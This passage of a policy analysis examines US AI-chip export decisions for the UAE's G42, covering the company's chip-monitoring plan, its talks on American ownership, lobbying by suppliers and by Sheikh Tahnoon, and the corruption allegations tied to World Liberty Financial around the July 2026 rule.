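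The UAE had reasons to stay close to China. China was its largest trading partner, and non-oil trade between them exceeded $70 billion in 2022, according to the Washington Institute. Soon after Microsoft's investment in 2024, the UAE's president travelled to Beijing and described AI as an area for closer cooperation.

G42's own behaviour fits the argument less well. It moved away from China in 2023 under American pressure. Peng Xiao gave a commercial reason as well as a political one, saying that Chinese AI companies were "not leaders in this domain". When its licences stalled in 2025, G42 built up computing capacity in the United States and worked more closely with the American chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm.

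None of this shows what would have happened if Washington had refused outright, because G42 still hoped for American licences and would have hurt its chances by going back to Huawei. The threat of refusal seems to have given Washington a good deal of influence over the company, which an actual refusal might have ended.

Even if selling is the better choice, it does not resolve the critics' concern about how the chips are used afterwards. Gallagher's letter had warned about Huawei using cloud services through G42, and knowing where a chip is does not show who is using it. A company in Singapore could rent a thousand chips from G42 and give its login to engineers in Shenzhen. Every chip would still be in Abu Dhabi, and the records would show an approved customer. The worry has some basis, since TNW reports that US officials have been concerned about a gap in the rules that let Chinese companies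 buy advanced Nvidia servers through overseas subsidiaries.

Besides tracking location, G42 wants to use cryptography to track computing by the token, the small piece of text or data that an AI model processes. That could produce reliable records of how much work a cluster did and for which account, but G42 would still need to find out who was behind the account. Its current monitoring might catch a customer training a very large model, but someone using an existing model for surveillance or weapons research would be much harder to spot.

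Tracking chips also does little to secure the building and the people in it. McCaul and Moolenaar worried about research, engineering knowledge and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A dishonest employee could copy weights without moving any hardware. G42's staff screening and access controls address that risk, but G42's own description of them is weaker evidence than an independent inspection would be. Separately, Iran has threatened the OpenAI data centre that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, according to TNW.

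The monitoring plan looks strongest against smuggling, which is the easiest form of diversion to detect. Its effectiveness against remote use depends largely on how well G42 knows its customers and how much American officials can see.

### Talks on American ownership

In 2026 G42 began considering a larger concession, selling much of itself to Americans. Days after the July rule, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In early September Bloomberg reported that G42 had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors. Two days later, according to AGBI, Bloomberg reported that G42 was also considering selling a majority stake to American companies.

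One purpose of the majority sale would be to keep G42's access to chips after its permission to obtain them without a licence expires in April 2027. Bloomberg's sources also described an alternative, creating a new corporate entity in the United States, and said G42 had not made a final decision. A G42 representative declined to comment. By early December 2026, no sale appeared to have been publicly announced.

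G42 already had American investors in Microsoft and Silver Lake, but a majority owner could normally choose the board and replace the management. That would answer some of the doubts about Peng Xiao and Emirati control, unless the sale terms left the existing leadership in charge. BIS has not said whether majority American ownership would be enough to make G42 a "U.S. company". The new owners would still have to screen the customers using the chips remotely.

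## The campaign to loosen the rules, from the AI Diffusion Rule to July 2026

American chip and cloud companies wanted to end the AI Diffusion Rule's limits in every country where they did business, while Sheikh Tahnoon wanted chips for the UAE, and for G42 in particular. Both got much of what they wanted in May 2025. Their interests diverged that October, when the Trump administration licensed exports to the UAE for American companies but reportedly left out G42.

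### American suppliers against the AI Diffusion Rule

Nvidia, like Microsoft, warned that export limits would push American allies towards China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said the company could have reinvested its lost revenue in American jobs and innovation, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. Neither argument was specific to the UAE, but Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that chip companies were looking for new buyers in the Gulf and AI companies wanted the region's capital and energy.

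The suppliers needed different things from Washington. Nvidia can sell chips for Abu Dhabi to either G42 or an American cloud company. Oracle and Microsoft run data centres themselves, so they could benefit from rules that let American operators into the UAE but delayed G42's access to chips. Microsoft had also invested in G42, which gave it a reason to want the company to succeed.

The companies were lobbying a sympathetic administration. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance made clear at a Paris summit that the administration planned to abandon Biden's safety-centred approach to AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. After scrapping the rule, the administration warned that blanket restrictions could push allies and emerging markets towards Chinese suppliers, as Reuters reported in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The companies had made almost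 exactly the same argument, but officials may already have believed it before anyone lobbied them.

The companies' LDA reports are little help in measuring their influence because they do not divide spending by issue. Even if a company spent its entire reported total on export controls, most of the money could have gone to lobbying about China. In July 2025, for example, President Trump lifted a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chips there after meeting Huang, according to Middle East Eye. Nvidia's report would not separate spending on that issue from spending on the UAE.

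### Sheikh Tahnoon's diplomacy in 2025

Sheikh Tahnoon had already spent months trying to persuade American officials that the UAE would meet their conditions. He accepted outside compliance checks and argued that AI would be central to the Emirati economy after oil, according to NDTV's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

Tahnoon took the case for looser chip rules to Trump at the White House in March 2025. The UAE also pledged that year to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, more than twice its annual economic output. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was central to the talks on chips. Fortune (2025) reported that he spent several days in the UAE before Trump's visit in May and met Tahnoon there.

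In Abu Dhabi, Trump announced that the two countries had agreed to "create a path" for the UAE to buy advanced American chips, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. The plan reportedly allowed 500,000 chips a year. G42 would receive a fifth of them, or 100,000, and American companies operating in the new campus would receive the rest, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. G42 still needed export licences.

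Those licences were slow to arrive. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Middle East Eye, that the Commerce Department did not plan to approve any chips for G42. The October approvals likewise left out G42, Tahnoon's own company. They went to American companies and began to deliver the part of the May plan that most benefited American cloud companies.

G42's approval in November covered up to 35,000 chips, about a third of its planned annual share. Tahnoon's access to the White House had not been enough to get the company all it wanted, or to get it quickly.

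### The Iran war and the Indian precedent

The two governments were still discussing licences after the war with Iran began. A joint working group met on March 26, 2026, after which the State Department reaffirmed its commitment to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

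According to the embassy's UAE Preferred site, the two sides at the meeting also discussed making licensing more predictable. A government official who spoke there encouraged participants to keep engaging with Congress about the partnership.

Tahnoon and other Emirati officials also approached the White House directly after the war began. They pointed to India, which had gained better trade treatment after becoming a major defence partner of the United States, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Emirati officials indicated that G42 planned to become a US company owned mainly by American investors.

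The Obama administration named India a "Major Defense Partner" in 2016, and two years later India received licence-free access to a wide range of military and dual-use technology, according to Just Security. This was a useful precedent for the UAE because India had gained the access without a formal alliance. But Just Security describes the partner title as a grey area for technology transfer, more flexible and transactional than an alliance. The UAE could use the title to argue for better treatment, but the title did not guarantee it.

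The UAE could also point to its record in the war. According to the Wall Street Journal's summary, carried by Libnanews (2026), it conducted dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. In July, BIS gave the UAE a status that no other Middle Eastern state has, not even Israel or Saudi Arabia, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

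### World Liberty Financial and the Binance deal

During these talks, Tahnoon had a financial relationship with the president's family. Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024. Its other founders included Steve Witkoff, soon to be Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons Zach and Alex.

The fullest public chronology of the relationship is *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority staff. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, released it in June 2026. The report relies mainly on published journalism, so it does not independently confirm the stories it cites.

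In December 2024, after Trump named him envoy, Witkoff attended a crypto conference in the UAE and met Tahnoon. About a week later, two companies called Aryam Investment 1 were set up, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi. On January 16, 2025, four days before the inauguration, Aryam agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million.

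The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later, on January 31, 2026, and a World Liberty spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune two days after that, as Weiss (2026) reported. Two of Tahnoon's lieutenants had signed the deal for the buyer. Eric Trump also signed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026).

The deal also brought G42 executives into World Liberty. Peng Xiao and general counsel Martin Edelman joined its board, and Fiacc Larkin became its chief strategic adviser while continuing to work at G42. Senior people at G42, which was seeking chips, therefore had regular business with the president's family.

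Tahnoon was also linked to a second transaction, through MGX. Reuters reported in March 2025 that MGX was investing $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. In early May, about two weeks before Trump visited Abu Dhabi, World Liberty announced that MGX would pay with USD1, World Liberty's new stablecoin.

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, which for USD1 is one dollar. The issuer receives a dollar for each token and can earn interest on it until the token is redeemed. Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. Bloomberg calculated then that a 4% return would produce $80 million a year, with the Trump family entitled to about $30 million of it. That income depended both on MGX's choice to pay in USD1 and on Binance keeping the tokens.

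The minority staff wrote that the deal raised World Liberty's market capitalisation from $127 million to over $2.1 billion. The increase almost exactly matches the $2 billion payment, so the figures probably measure the USD1 in circulation rather than the company's value.

The ties continued after the July 2026 rule. In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Tahnoon and co-investors held 49% of the holding company through which World Liberty was seeking a bank charter, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). A federal bank regulator had preliminarily approved the proposed bank a few weeks earlier.

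That month, World Liberty disclosed some of the ownership chain in court while defending a lawsuit by the crypto investor Justin Sun. The disclosure named Trump's revocable trust and two investment vehicles that led back to the UAE, according to *State of WLFI* (WLFireside, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the company. The disclosure did not give each owner's percentage.

### The charges in Congress and the replies

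The minority staff listed ten events that they described as policy actions benefiting the UAE. The table adds who else each one affected.

| Date | Event | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | US clearance of G42's investment in the American chip company Cerebras | G42 and Cerebras |
| May 8, 2025 | A faster review programme for foreign investors | Foreign investors generally, though the UAE had lobbied for it |
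| May 13, 2025 | End of enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Buyers worldwide |
| May 13, 2025 | Approval of a $1.4 billion arms sale | The UAE |
| May 14, 2025 | Preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips a year | The UAE and American cloud companies |
| May 29, 2025 | End of a securities lawsuit against Binance | Binance, as other crypto cases were also ending |
| October 22, 2025 | Pardon of Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | Zhao and Binance |
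| November 19, 2025 | Approval of 35,000 chips for G42 | G42, with the same allowance for Saudi Arabia's Humain |
| January 22, 2026 | MGX's 15% stake in TikTok's US business | MGX and other investors |
| February 23, 2026 | G42's announcement of its chip-monitoring plan | G42, which made the announcement itself |

Only three of the ten were American decisions about chip exports. The end of the AI Diffusion Rule is weak evidence of a favour to the UAE because it lifted limits on most of the world. The November approval is stronger evidence, but Humain received the same terms. The July 2026 rule, issued after the staff wrote, gave the UAE more specific advantages than any of these three decisions.

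The staff also challenged G42's claim to have broken with China. They cited a Bloomberg report that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's China fund in 2024, which would mean some of the holdings stayed in Abu Dhabi. They also cited an October 2025 Financial Times report about intelligence indicating that G42 had provided technology that China used to improve its missiles. The staff described the technology as American, while the newspaper called it "UAE technology" in its headline, a difference that matters for export controls.

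Democrats had raised the World Liberty stake with Jacob Helberg at the February 2026 House hearing where he praised G42's monitoring plan. According to TNW, he replied that the question wrongly assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, because the United States wants to export AI chips. His answer explains why the administration might sell chips to the UAE without any private deal, but not why it chose G42 as a buyer or why the approvals came when they did.

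Warren renewed her criticism on July 10, the day BIS changed the rules. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she called the change a "corrupt deal" and said Trump had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty sale. The figure came from Trump's financial disclosure, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*. She asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to testify. Four days later, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said, "It smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme."

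The White House denied any conflict of interest, and both it and World Liberty were still denying one in late November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Earlier that month Trump had confirmed that he co-owned World Liberty but said he knew nothing about its Emirati investors. That claim might be a defence of his decisions in 2025, but it is harder to accept for July 2026, more than five months after the stake became national news.

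The denial of any conflict is also hard to reconcile with the ownership. A conflict of interest exists when an official's public decisions could affect a private interest, whether or not that interest changes the decisions. Trump's administration was deciding what Tahnoon's company could buy while Tahnoon was an investor in Trump's company. Bribery is a separate and much more serious charge that would require evidence of an exchange.

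By October 2026, a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, had filed a suit accusing Trump and World Liberty of profiting from UAE-linked deals in violation of the Constitution (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). World Liberty says it follows all US laws.

The corruption accusations have come mainly from Democrats, but members of both parties are concerned about chip exports. Warren has sponsored chip-control bills with the Republicans Jim Banks and Tom Cotton. In October 2025, the Senate passed an early version of one of these bills, which would have given American buyers priority over customers in countries of concern. Warren's office included the UAE among those countries.

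### Possible reasons for the July 2026 rule

Emirati help in the war is the best-supported explanation for the timing. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that BIS publicly cited this help, together with the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner. The explanation is specific to the UAE and also fits the easier terms for military goods. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the change for years, according to Semafor, and obtained it within months of the war's start.

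The UAE's military help is a weaker reason to trust it with a data centre. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner in the war with Iran but had not necessarily shown it could keep a data centre secure. The war also does not explain why the new list of approved chip recipients includes Apple and Meta.

Lobbying and the war probably worked together. The same request had failed under earlier administrations, and the war gave Tahnoon a new argument and a reason to make it directly to the White House. The Wall Street Journal reported this approach, but there is no public record of the conversations, so we cannot tell whether he changed anyone's mind or asked for something officials already planned to give.

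Investment is a less convincing explanation. The matching investments that BIS cited were an existing commitment that the UAE had only reaffirmed. The $1.4 trillion pledge was more than a year old, and in July an Emirati minister said the country was ahead of schedule on it. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes hundreds of billions of dollars of AI investment in "both countries", so some of the money will build Emirati capacity.

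Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the controls so much. That criticism is persuasive about investment. Washington may have gained help in the war, but the UAE had already given much of it before BIS acted.

American suppliers benefited from the rule, which removed limits on data centres that Microsoft and OpenAI had planned in the UAE. Experts told the Wall Street Journal that the change in chip access could be worth billions of dollars. The American companies on the list also avoided the April 2027 deadline that G42 faces. These terms fit what suppliers wanted, but they do not show that any supplier asked for the rule.

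Competition with China explains the administration's general preference for selling chips abroad. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud already operate in the UAE, so American companies have Chinese rivals there. But Reuters reported that organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, warned that the new rule would make the UAE "a back door for China". He also said it would worsen the chip shortage and slow AI development in the United States, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

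There is good evidence of the private payments and financial relationships, but no public evidence that they caused the rule. CNBC found no sign in the rule's text that the World Liberty dealings had influenced the Commerce Department. Some of the history is also evidence against a simple exchange. G42 waited ten months after the World Liberty purchase for its November 2025 approval, and MGX, which used the Trump family's stablecoin, received less than G42 in July 2026.

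Neither fact rules out influence. An investment can create goodwill even if it isn't tied to a particular decision, and officials can favour a president's business partner without being told to. The investment, the pledge, the lobbying and the war all came before the rule, so the order of events can't show whether any one of them influenced it. Better evidence would be internal records showing who proposed the special terms for G42, when, and whether career officials objected. Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena such records after the party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.
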